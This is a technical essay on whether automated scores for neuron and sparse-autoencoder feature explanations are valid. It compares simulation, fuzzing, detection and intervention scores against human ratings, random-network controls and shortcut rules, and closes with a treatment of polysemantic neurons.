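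Some disagreements arise because two scores correctly measure different things. One feature is active on verbs such as "is", and its explanation mentions verbs that link a subject to additional information. The detection score is 0.43 because almost any text contains such a verb, so the explanation doesn't help the grader pick out the activating texts. The fuzzing score is 0.90 because the explanation does help the grader recognise a correctly marked verb. Another explanation, which describes web addresses with query parameters, scores 0.97 on fuzzing, where the grader only has to tell marked links from other marked words, but 0.19 on simulation, where the grader has to decide which part of the link is active. Whether these are good explanations depends on whether "accuracy" includes the exact location of the activation, which the definition of the construct should specify before anyone computes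 a correlation.

Other disagreements come from errors in scoring. A feature that is active on "plus" and similar words scored 0.73 on simulation, because the simulator correctly picked out "plus" in sentences about installation costs and potato bread. It scored only 0.43 on embedding, because those sentences are not about conjunctions and so their embeddings were not similar to that of an explanation that mentions conjunctions. The simulator also makes errors. On a subset of 100 explanations, replacing Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator raised simulation's correlation with each of the other four scores by 0.06 to 0.08.

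Agreement between these scores is also easier to get than it looks, because fuzzing and detection use the same grader and very similar prompts. In both, the grader sees five texts at a time and answers with a list of ones and zeros. The correlation of 0.73 between the two scores is therefore partly a measure of reliability, by Campbell and Fiske's definition. If the grader misunderstands an explanation, both scores fall. If the scores share their texts, both also fall when a feature's sample contains unusually difficult ones. Unreliability normally limits how high a correlation can be, but that limit assumes independent errors, so it need not hold here.

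Scores can also give different results when whole autoencoders are compared. When van der Ben and colleagues compared two autoencoder designs on Pythia-160M, the designs' averages differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, 0.10 on purity and 0.01 on fuzzing. The result of a comparison that reported only one of these scores would therefore depend on which score was chosen.

### Human ratings of 81 features

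In the same paper, people judged the explanations of 81 features. For each of about 700 texts, at least five per feature, a person chose one of four options. These ranged from the explanation being unrelated to the text to it describing the activation of the tokens. Each feature's average rating was compared with its automatic scores. The intervals in the table are approximate and based on the sample size.

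| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.79 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.73 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.42 to 0.72 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.12 to 0.53 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.51 |

With only 81 features, fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could easily be due to chance, but its lead over surprisal and embedding is much less likely to be.

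The surprisal and embedding scores use different models and quite different calculations, and their correlation of 0.79 is the highest of all ten. Yet these two scores agree least with human ratings. A likely reason is that both respond mainly to whether the explanation and the text are about the same topic, which is a poor guide to features that track grammar or single words. Very different methods can agree because they share a bias, so convergent evidence is stronger when it comes from three or four methods than from two.

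Similarity between the two methods may also inflate the correlation between fuzzing and human ratings. The fourth option on the scale only makes sense if people could see which tokens were active, so their task was close to fuzzing, where the grader judges marked tokens against an explanation. The options also seem to assume that each text activates the feature, in which case the ratings would be little help in detecting explanations that are too broad. People also make mistakes, so the correlation of 0.69 is not a direct measure of fuzzing's accuracy.

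### A correlation of −0.1 among the best explanations

These fairly encouraging figures seem to clash with a result in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.1 between simulation scores and F1, which combines precision and recall on strings chosen to test each explanation. On its own, this result suggests that the simulation score contains no information about accuracy.

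But all 300 neurons in their sample had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Restricting the range of one variable lowers its correlation with others. Height is very useful in basketball, for example, but it predicts less among professionals, who are nearly all tall. If the relation between two measures is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, then

r in the restricted group = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

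where r is the correlation in the full population and u is the restricted group's standard deviation divided by the population's. Suppose that simulation scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 over all GPT-2 XL neurons and 0.05 among those above 0.8, so that u is 0.25. A correlation of 0.6 in the population would shrink to 0.15 / √0.6625, or 0.18, in the restricted group. A correlation of 0.3 would shrink to 0.08.

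A large correlation was therefore unlikely in this sample. But range restriction shrinks a correlation towards zero and does not make it negative. With 300 neurons, the 95% interval around −0.1 runs from about −0.21 to 0.01, which excludes 0.18 and narrowly excludes 0.08. This is only mild evidence that simulation scores stop correlating with accuracy at the extreme top of the range, because the standard deviations are guesses and the relationship may not be linear there.

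Huang and colleagues' random pairings suggest that the two measures would agree over a wider range of explanations. The random pairs had an F1 of zero, and a mismatched explanation would normally have a low simulation score too. Adding these pairs to the sample would make the correlation strongly positive, even though the scores of the 300 real explanations would stay the same.

Which correlation matters depends on how the score is used. Discarding very poor explanations requires the score to work over the full range, and the evidence for that is reasonable. But ranking explanations that score above 0.8, such as trusting a 0.95 more than a 0.82, relies on the correlation within that restricted range, for which there is no evidence.

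### Intervening on the unit

The comparisons so far are all between judgements about texts. An experimenter can also change a unit's activation while the model is running and observe the effect on the output. This check is more independent because the subject model produces the result, so no grader has to predict it.

OpenAI's 2023 study included a check of this kind, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's real activations with simulated ones and measures how much the model's output changes. Puri and colleagues cite it among several studies that found that activation-based and output-based scores often correlate. But ablation scoring does not test whether the explanation describes the neuron's effect on the output. If a simulator predicted the activations perfectly, the output would not change and the score would be perfect, even if the explanation contained nothing about what the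 neuron does. In the matrix, ablation scoring is therefore another method for measuring accuracy about inputs. Its advantage is that it gives more weight to errors that change the model's output more.

Huang and colleagues tested effects more directly with interchange interventions, which copy an activation from one run of the model into another. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. The experimenter runs the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023, records a neuron's activation, and inserts it into the 2023 run. If the neuron represents the year, the model should now answer 2001. Other tasks involved unit conversion, verb tenses and capital cities. They used only prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly without intervention.

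No single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task, so the study tested groups of neurons. It took the neurons whose explanations mentioned the relevant concept, such as numbers or places, and ranked them by GPT-4's score. It then swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, and counted how often the output changed as predicted. On most tasks, this happened about as often as with randomly chosen neurons. Neurons with explanations about numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen by how well their activations separated tokens that name the concept from other tokens, without using the explanations. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect.

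The third method also used only information about inputs, and it found neurons that mattered. So single layers do matter for these tasks, and knowing what activates a neuron can help predict its effects. The explanations must therefore have lost or distorted that information, which fits with their low precision and recall. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the experimenters tested the third method's neurons on the same inputs used to choose them.

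### Features that detect and features that promote

EleutherAI's intervention score uses a language model to judge the effects of autoencoder features. The subject model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature's activation raised. A second model then estimates how probable the explanation is after each continuation:

intervention score = average of [log p(explanation | altered text) − log p(explanation | normal text)]

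A strong enough intervention makes the model repeat a few words, which is trivial to explain. The method therefore compares interventions only at equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's next-token probabilities. At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, real explanations scored higher than explanations shuffled between features, and features of a trained autoencoder scored higher than those of a random autoencoder.

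In the same layer, features with higher fuzzing scores had slightly lower intervention scores. The experiment used two explanations per feature. The fuzzing score measured the quality of one written from activating texts, and the intervention score measured the quality of one written from the tokens that the intervention made more probable. The correlation therefore means that features with easily described inputs tend to have slightly less easily described effects, and it does not show that good input explanations are bad at predicting effects.

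Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave an input score and an output score to 2,600 features of Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 of Gemma 2 9B. They found a sharper division, with few features scoring high on both. Both scores use the 20 tokens that each feature promotes most, calculated from the model's weights. A feature's input score is the share of its strongest activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score is the rise in probability of the list's best-ranked token when an experimenter raises the feature's activation. Features in early layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in late layers tended to have the reverse.

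The difference matters for steering, which means raising a feature's activation to push the model's writing towards a concept. One feature, active on the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues raised it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over. When they raised a feature for hair, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, to a suitable strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 roughly doubled the number of related words in the steered text.

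Their input score does not measure how well anyone could explain the inputs. A feature that was active on "trade" and promoted "war" would have an input score of zero because the two words differ, even though what activates it and what it promotes are both easy to describe. The study shows that features often promote something different from what activates them, but not that accuracy about one is unrelated to accuracy about the other. Settling that would require a matrix of explanations.

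### Explanations written from outputs

If a feature's effects on the model's output don't match the inputs that activate it, an explainer given only activating texts will miss those effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two other kinds of evidence in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. Vocabulary projection gives the explainer the tokens that the feature most promotes or suppresses according to the model's weights. Token change raises the feature's activation on 32 random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most. For the MLP features of Gemma 2 models, each method needed at most a hundredth of the computation used to collect activating texts.

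Each explanation went through an input test and an effects test. In the input test, a language model used the explanation to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The explanation passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. In the effects test, a judge read three sets of texts, one generated with the unit's activation raised and two with other units raised, and had to pick the set that matched the explanation. A random guess would be right a third of the time. This test is much like the effects version of detection in the matrix above.

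In the main experiments, explanations written from activating texts did better on tests of inputs, and explanations written from outputs did better on tests of effects, often by a wide margin. The results in the appendix fit this pattern less well. These are the percentages of explanations that passed each test for autoencoder features from the MLP layers, which contain the network's neurons. The margins of error are at most three points.

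| Evidence the explainer saw | Llama-3.1-8B, inputs | Llama-3.1-8B, effects | GPT-2 small, inputs | GPT-2 small, effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4 | 49.6 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2 | 48.2 | 6.3 | 38.3 |
| Token change | 25.4 | 53.1 | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| Activating texts and token change | 65.8 | 48.9 | 51.1 | 40.3 |

The choice of evidence changed the results on inputs by more than 30 points, but those on effects by only about 5 or 6. In GPT-2 small, explanations based on activating texts predicted effects no better than guessing, and the others did not do much better. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the effects test as fairly noisy, which would also make real differences harder to detect.

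Combining both kinds of evidence also improved the results on inputs by about 10 points. Some of that gain is probably genuine, because many features promote words related to what activates them. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that longer explanations have an advantage on this test, which would make length a source of construct-irrelevant variance. The test uses the highest activation anywhere in a sentence, so an explanation that mentions more things gives the sentence writer more chances to include an activating word.

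They also compared the two kinds of explanation by hand for 100 Gemma features whose explanations had passed both tests. The explanations were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output explanation was a more general version of the input one, and for another 23 the two described different aspects that made sense together. One feature, for example, is active on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war". For the remaining 13, the two explanations had no clear relation. Since they left out features that failed either test, the share of unrelated pairs among all features could well be higher.

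Output explanations can help find inputs that activate a feature but that a corpus search misses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features of Gemma 2 2B that had never been active in Neuronpedia's data and built prompts from the tokens those features promote. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, and 9% of those in the MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted of one word at the start of a text, an unusual position, so these features may still do little in ordinary writing. *SAEExplainer* (2026) also uses the paired test to evaluate a newer explainer.

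### Three measures of inputs and one of effects

Puri and colleagues' framework, FADE, comes closest to measuring both traits for every explanation. Clarity, responsiveness and purity concern inputs. Faithfulness concerns effects, and its formula is

faithfulness = (highest share of concept-related texts − share with the unit switched off) / (1 − share with the unit switched off)

The "highest share" is the best result across several intervention strengths, and negative values count as zero. If 5% of texts mention the concept with the unit switched off and 24% mention it at the best strength, faithfulness is (0.24 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.2.

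The averages below are for autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B. The first two rows differ in the explainer, and the last two differ in the evidence the explainer used.

| Explanations | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| By GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| From activating texts | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
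| From the tokens the feature promotes | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

A better explainer raises all four measures, but faithfulness hardly improves beyond the smallest model. From Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o, faithfulness rose only from 0.15 to 0.17, while purity rose from 0.61 to 0.73. Giving the explainer 20 worked examples instead of none improved the three input measures and left faithfulness unchanged. Explanations written from promoted tokens had the highest faithfulness and the lowest clarity. One would expect these results if accuracy about inputs and accuracy about effects are separate traits.

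It is weaker evidence than a matrix would give, because these are averages over different sets of explanations. They don't show whether the explanations that do well on purity do badly on faithfulness. Responsiveness and purity also come from the same ratings of the same texts, so they would tend to rise and fall together anyway. Faithfulness is also noisy, since the explanations from activating texts in the third row score between 0.16 and 0.21 in different experiments in the paper, a spread about as large as most of the differences between methods.

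Low faithfulness can also come from the unit rather than its explanation. For neurons of Gemma 2 2B, faithfulness averaged between 0.009 and 0.025 depending on the layer, although clarity in the same layers was between 0.44 and 0.67. One neuron among thousands usually has too little influence to change the topic of a text, as Huang and colleagues also found, so even a perfect description of its effects would score close to zero. The measure also ignores suppression, so a neuron that stops the model from mentioning a concept would not score higher for doing so, even if its explanation described this correctly.

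### What an explanation of inputs promises

Defenders of the usual scores can reply that these tests are unfair, because an explanation written from activating texts is a claim about what activates the unit. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its explanations did not cover effects. An explanation can correctly describe what activates a unit without showing what the unit does.

This is largely right as a defence of the scores. If accuracy about inputs and accuracy about effects are different traits, discriminant validity requires a score of one to be a poor measure of the other. A low correlation between simulation and faithfulness scores would then support simulation as a measure of accuracy about inputs. It would count against simulation only if someone had claimed that the simulation score measures a unit's role in the model.

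Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about models by the evidence they require. A claim of association requires only observation, while a claim about what would happen after a change requires an intervention. They place automatic explanations in the first group because the evidence supports the claim that a description predicts when a feature is active on new text. Yet researchers commonly assume, often without noticing, that the description names the concept the feature stands for in the model, which requires much more evidence. People who see a feature labeled "honesty" may turn it up and expect a more honest model, but even a perfect detection score would give them no reason to expect that.

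The reply also doesn't cover Huang and colleagues' experiment, where information about inputs was enough to find neurons with an effect, but the explanations still failed to find them. The explanations failed at least partly because they didn't describe inputs well enough, which is what they were meant to do.

Interventions also have limits as a criterion. Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If changing some activations makes the model refuse, that supports a claim about this change on the prompts tested. It does not show that those activations are the model's mechanism for refusing, or that the change would work against a new way of tricking the model. An effect score depends on the prompts and intervention strengths chosen, just as a simulation score depends on the texts chosen, so it needs the same reliability checks before it can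 serve as a standard for anything else.

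## Scores reached without a true explanation

If pupils who see only the questions on a reading test do almost as well as pupils who read the passage, the scores are poor evidence of reading, even if the test is reliable and agrees with other tests of the same design. Explanation scores need the same check, because a valid score stays low when there is no true explanation to measure. The Extra Labels Test only made a correct explanation too broad, while each of the four controls below removes something entirely.

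| Control | What the researcher removes | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled explanation | The match between the explanation and the unit | The grader's answers do not depend on this unit's explanation |
| Explanation-free rule | The explanation and the meaning of the text | The way the test was built gives the answers away |
| Random unit | What the autoencoder learned | A high score does not show that an autoencoder has learned anything |
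| Untrained network | What the subject model learned | A high score does not show that a feature reflects the model's training |

A shuffled explanation or an explanation-free rule has no accuracy to measure, so a score well above chance is a fault in the scoring method. High scores for random units and untrained networks are less clearly a fault, because a random unit still responds to something, and a sentence may describe that correctly.

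### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with three random versions of each. The first was the model before training. For the second, they replaced each weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. The third was similar but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model.

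They trained autoencoders on several layers of every version and sampled 100 features from each. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and graded them by fuzzing, with scores reported as AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. As a noise control, they fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding. The word "papers" was therefore a different list of numbers each time, so no feature could track it.

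In Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. The random versions did worse in the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also tried training the autoencoders for two of the models on ten times as much text, but it made little difference.

The scores did reflect some faults. They fell sharply in the later layers for a Pythia-1B autoencoder trained on only a million tokens. But another autoencoder for the same model, with 1/32 of the usual number of features, still got similar scores even though it reconstructed the activations much less accurately.

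Why would a network with random weights have features that anyone can describe? One possibility is that the structure of the input survives the random weights. Suppose that an input vector x comes from a long list z, nearly all zeros, that records which few properties the input has:

x = Dz + noise

The matrix D packs the long list into a shorter one. If the network then multiplies x by random weights W, the result is

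Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

Only the directions that carry the list z have changed, so an autoencoder can still look for z. Real layers do more than multiply, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that small random networks preserve this sparse structure or even add to it. They do not determine which of these effects explains the results in Pythia.

### Features that respond to one word

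The random networks' features were simpler than the trained ones. To measure this, Heap and colleagues took each feature's top texts and calculated the share pᵢ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token i. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0. If a feature's activation is spread evenly over eight tokens, its entropy is 3 bits.

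In the trained models, entropy rose from early to late layers, as expected if later features depend less on particular words. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. High-entropy features in the random versions of Pythia-6.9B tended to score poorly, and only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still scored well. Averaging scores over 100 features hides this difference because a feature for one word is easy to explain and grade.

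A 2023 experiment on a one-layer transformer contradicts Heap and colleagues' findings less than they suggest. They cite it as a case in which automated scores separated the trained model from a random one. A human rater did prefer the trained model's features, but the rating scheme also gave points for sensible effects on the output, which a random model's features can hardly have. The median automated simulation score was higher for the random model. The random model's single-token features scored very well, and its other features scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons. Among features not tied to a single token, the trained model's scored higher. Both experiments therefore suggest reporting single-token features separately, which takes almost no extra work.

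### Is this a failure of the score?

If a feature responds to "papers", a high score for the explanation "the word 'papers'" is correct whether the network's weights are trained or random. Heap and colleagues accept that a random network performs a basic kind of computation and that an autoencoder might describe it faithfully.

If the score is meant to measure how accurately an explanation describes a unit's inputs, the relevant control is therefore the noise version, where explanations had nothing to describe correctly. Fuzzing scores fell to near chance there, as valid scores should. The results from random networks are evidence against a different inference, that an autoencoder with a high average score has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues limit their conclusion to this and do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

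I would accept this defence in principle, but it assumes that the random networks' explanations are mostly accurate, and the examples are mixed.

Heap and colleagues show nine features from the random networks, and each responds to a single word or piece of a word in the texts shown. The explanation of the "papers" feature names the word, but the explanation of a feature for "Stark", as in "Tony Stark" and "Starkville", describes people or entities with authority over something. Another feature is active on the letters "lat", but its explanation describes nouns and adjectives "found in various contexts". The paper doesn't give scores beside these examples, so they don't show whether the grader gave the bad explanations low scores.

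### Autoencoders with random parts

A researcher can also keep the trained model and randomise the autoencoder. Each feature has encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and decoder weights, which set the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made three baselines by restricting one or the other:

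- The *frozen decoder* keeps every direction at its random starting value.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to the starting value stays at 0.8 or more.
- The *frozen encoder* keeps the encoder weights random, so that training can adjust only the activation threshold and the decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues tested these baselines on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. For the explanation scores, they sampled 200 features from each autoencoder. GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations, then classified 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts per feature, so chance accuracy was 0.5. The fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88 (the abstract gives 0.87 for the baselines). They conclude that a high score doesn't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

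However, the soft-frozen decoder is a weak test of an explanation score, because the explanation describes when a feature is active, and the encoder in this baseline was free to learn that. The decoder directions were also not very random. The constraint allows a vector made of 0.8 parts its random starting direction and 0.6 parts any direction at right angles to it. Such a vector has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the second direction, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

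The frozen encoder is the closer equivalent of a random unit, and it scored much lower. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Even if all of those had scored 1 and the rest 0.7, the average would have been 0.79. The explanation score therefore separated learned activation patterns from random ones, although nearly a third of the random ones still looked fairly interpretable. Some of those may have had accurate explanations, as in the random networks.

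The paper's comparisons on other measures also need care, because the headline figures use whichever baseline did best on each measure. Across three training runs, the fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 comparisons of how well single features pick out known concepts, and 20 of 30 comparisons of targeted edits to the model's answers. The explanation scores come from a single run and were not tested for significance.

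A separate experiment with artificial data shows more clearly the problem with treating these measures as evidence of dictionary quality. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time, with some features much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. The experiment involved no explanations, but it shows that an autoencoder can miss most of the true features. A score computed only on the features it found would not reveal the omission. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

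### A rule that looks only at the marks

Rules that don't use an explanation test the items rather than the units. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of a GPT-2 small autoencoder. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B had judged the marked tokens in all but one of the runs.

The activating texts were 17-token excerpts cut around the feature's highest activation. In 91.3% of them, that peak was on the ninth token, in the centre. Since the software marks strongly active tokens, the centre token nearly always had a mark. In the non-activating texts, the software picked tokens to mark at random, but it reset its random-number generator each time, so it kept marking the same positions, which almost never included the centre.

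A rule that predicts "yes" whenever the centre token has a mark uses neither the explanation nor the words, yet its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Counting the marks gave 0.969, because non-activating texts had 3.6 marks on average and activating texts had 1.9.

Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced them. The centre rule's result depends on that inference. If the marks in non-activating texts had been in truly random positions, the rule's accuracy would have been 0.880, and it would have beaten the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance. The count rule's accuracy of 0.969 is the safer figure because it does not depend on where those marks were.

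Other software has different flaws. The table compares the rules with the stored graders where available. The position rule checks the centre token in the Neuronpedia runs. In the 32-token texts built with delphi, EleutherAI's scoring library, it checks token 24, counting from zero.

| Source of the texts | Language models | Position rule | Count rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small, 500 features | 0.838 | 0.979 | 0.969 |
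| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | 0.794 | 0.552 | 0.981 |
| delphi, default settings, 50 features | None stored | 0.978 | 0.944 |

The delphi result is easy to check by hand. For any yes-or-no rule,

balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + share of "yes" on activating texts − share of "yes" on the others)

In delphi, token 24 is marked in every non-activating text but in only 4.3% of activating texts. A rule that labels a text as activating whenever token 24 is unmarked is therefore correct for 95.7% of activating texts and all non-activating texts, so its average accuracy across the two groups is (0.957 + 1)/2, or 0.98.

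The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to give each non-activating text the marks of a randomly chosen activating text. Any rule that uses only the marks would then give the answer "yes" equally often for both kinds of text, and its expected accuracy would be exactly 0.5. Chen derived this design but did not build or test it. Detection avoids the problem because its texts have no marks.

None of this proves that the language models used the marks as a shortcut. For each of three graders, Chen found 16 items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer. The graders accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating texts whose centre token was unmarked, and rejected all five non-activating texts whose centre token was marked. So they rarely followed the centre rule, though 16 items is a very small sample. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks, because their accuracy was somewhat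 higher on features where the count rule also did well.

### Differences between texts and within them

Simulation scores can also be raised by a shortcut, the rule mentioned earlier that predicts activity on the first five texts in OpenAI's data and none on the rest. Over 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, the rule averaged 0.227 and GPT-4's simulator averaged 0.160, with the rule scoring higher on 287 neurons. Chen devised the rule after seeing the data, so the comparison somewhat favors it. GPT-4 also never saw the order of the texts, so it could not have used that order to make its predictions.

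Such a rule can succeed because the correlation pools tokens from all the texts. For token t in text k, the real activation's distance from the overall average has two parts:

aₖₜ − ā = (aₖₜ − āₖ) + (āₖ − ā)

Here āₖ is the average activation in text k. The first part is the token's distance from its text's average, and the second is that text's distance from the overall average. The predictions split the same way.

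Putting both splits into the numerator of the correlation and multiplying out gives four sums. The two that mix a within-text part with a between-text part are zero, because the distances from a text's own average always cancel out within that text. Dividing the two remaining sums by the denominator gives

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

where

- r_w is the correlation after subtracting each text's average from its tokens
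- r_b is the correlation between the texts' real and predicted averages, weighted by length
- η² is the share of the variance in real activations that lies between texts
- η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

A rule that gives every token in a text the same value has no variation within texts, so η̂ is 1 and the first term is zero. Its score is r_b × η, which cannot exceed η.

Suppose two texts have four tokens each, with real activations of 0, 0, 8 and 0 in the first and all 0 in the second. The overall average is 1, and the squared distances from it add up to 56. The texts' averages are 2 and 0, each 1 away from the overall average, so the between-text part is 8 × 1² = 8. This gives η² = 8/56, so η ≈ 0.38. A rule that predicts 1 throughout the first text and 0 throughout the second would score 0.38 without identifying the active token.

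A predictor that knew each text's average activation but nothing about individual tokens would score η, which averaged 0.288 for the 400 neurons, well above GPT-4's 0.160. Yet most of GPT-4's score seems to have come from ranking tokens within texts, which such a predictor cannot do. Putting Chen's average values for GPT-4 into the formula gives about 0.13 for the within-text term and 0.02 for the between-text term. These figures are approximate because the average of a product is not the product of the averages.

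The split also helps when comparing simulators. Chen ran Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers, on the same neurons, texts and explanations. Jev scored 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4. Differences between texts accounted for 0.027 of that lead, and differences within texts for only 0.010. Without the split, a reader might overestimate how much better Jev was at finding the active words.

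### Real and shuffled explanations

To remove the position shortcut, Chen cut new 64-token excerpts from ordinary web text. For each of 49 features, five excerpts had an activation at a randomly chosen position, and five were random. Always predicting activity at the centre now gave a correlation of 0.003. The best single position for all features, chosen afterwards, gave only 0.015.

Chen then scored each feature with its own explanation and with one from another feature. The table includes the same comparison on OpenAI's texts.

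| Simulator | Texts | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Web text, 49 features | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Web text, 49 features | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Jev | OpenAI's, 400 neurons | 0.197 | 0.017 |

This is good evidence for simulation scoring, and it is the kind that Borsboom and colleagues' account of validity requires. Chen changed only the explanation, and the score fell almost to zero. On web text, 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from differences within texts, so knowing which excerpts were active could not have produced most of it. Llama used OpenAI's original all-at-once method, so the result does not depend on an undisclosed commercial model. Llama's margin was smaller, though. A rule that used the real activations to choose the best position for each feature scored 0.171, and Llama beat it on only 25 of the 49 features.

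Swapping in another feature's explanation is also a crude change, so a simulator can pass this test and still not detect that an explanation is slightly too broad. Tests that use top-and-random samples often have the same problem.

A simulator trained on flawed data also needs to be compared with a copy trained without explanations. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's excerpts to predict which tokens activate a feature, given the explanation. It scored 0.526 on new features. The same network trained with the explanation left blank scored 0.438, or 83% as much, so most of what the first network had learned did not require an explanation. On web text, the version trained with explanations fell to 0.193. The same comparison would be sensible for any fine-tuned simulator, including Transluce's.

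The shortcuts clearly affect how high features score, but Chen did not find that they change which features score highest. Jev averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts and 0.331 on web text, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower on web text. Part of that drop may come from the longer excerpts and the larger share of random ones. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.732. The scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts also correlated with those of the centre rule, at 0.512, but a test Chen had specified in advance did not show that the shortcut reorders features.

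That test would miss a moderate effect. Chen tried it on artificial rankings that mixed the web-text scores with the shortcut, and it detected the reordering every time only when the shortcut had a weight of at least 0.7.

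## Polysemantic neurons

An explanation can be true but cover only part of what a neuron responds to. For example, a neuron might respond to both cooking terms and place names, while its explanation mentions only cooking. Replacing the explanation with another unit's would not reveal the omission, because the score would still fall as expected.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each produce a large activation and changing those activations affects the model's behaviour related to both. The second condition makes the definition stricter than common usage, since most researchers who call a neuron polysemantic have looked only at what activates it, and changing one neuron in a language model seldom has a visible effect. The definition also allows a single concept to be something people have no word for.

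The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, which means that a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons. The two terms are easy to confuse, but polysemanticity is an observation about single neurons, whereas superposition is a claim about a whole layer. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts, whose strengths in a text are a and b:

neuron 1 = a + b

neuron 2 = a − b

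Both neurons respond to both concepts, but there is no superposition, because a is exactly half the sum of the activations and b is exactly half the difference. If the layer also had to represent a third concept, the two activations could no longer determine all three strengths. The layer could still represent all three concepts if they were rare, since usually no more than one would be present at a time. Representing more concepts than there are neurons in this way is called superposition, and it is why a sparse autoencoder needs more features than the layer has neurons.

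For grading explanations, the cause of polysemanticity matters less than the resulting pattern of activations. The simplest model of that pattern is a logical OR, in which the neuron activates if a text contains any of several concepts, so a correct explanation has to name all of them.

### A neuron for two concepts

Let a neuron be active on one text in 1,000. Of those texts, 60% contain A and the other 40% contain an unrelated concept B. An explanation that names only A has a precision of 1, because every text with A activates the neuron, and a recall of 0.6. If all the activations are equally strong and the neuron is active on a fraction γ of texts, the correlation over all text is

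r = √[0.6(1 − γ) / (1 − 0.6γ)]

This is 0.77 for the example neuron. The table compares four explanations. The "vague phrase" covers A, B and an equal number of texts that don't activate the neuron. The last column gives the usual result on five top-activating texts and five random ones, assuming A's activations are slightly stronger than B's.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | Correlation, all text | Correlation, top and random |
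|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.63 | None, as the simulator predicts no activity |
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A vague phrase | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |

All five top texts contain A, and a set of five random texts includes B only about 0.2% of the time. The sample therefore can't distinguish the complete explanation from the one that omits B. In Messick's terms, the score underrepresents the construct, because the test has no items about B.

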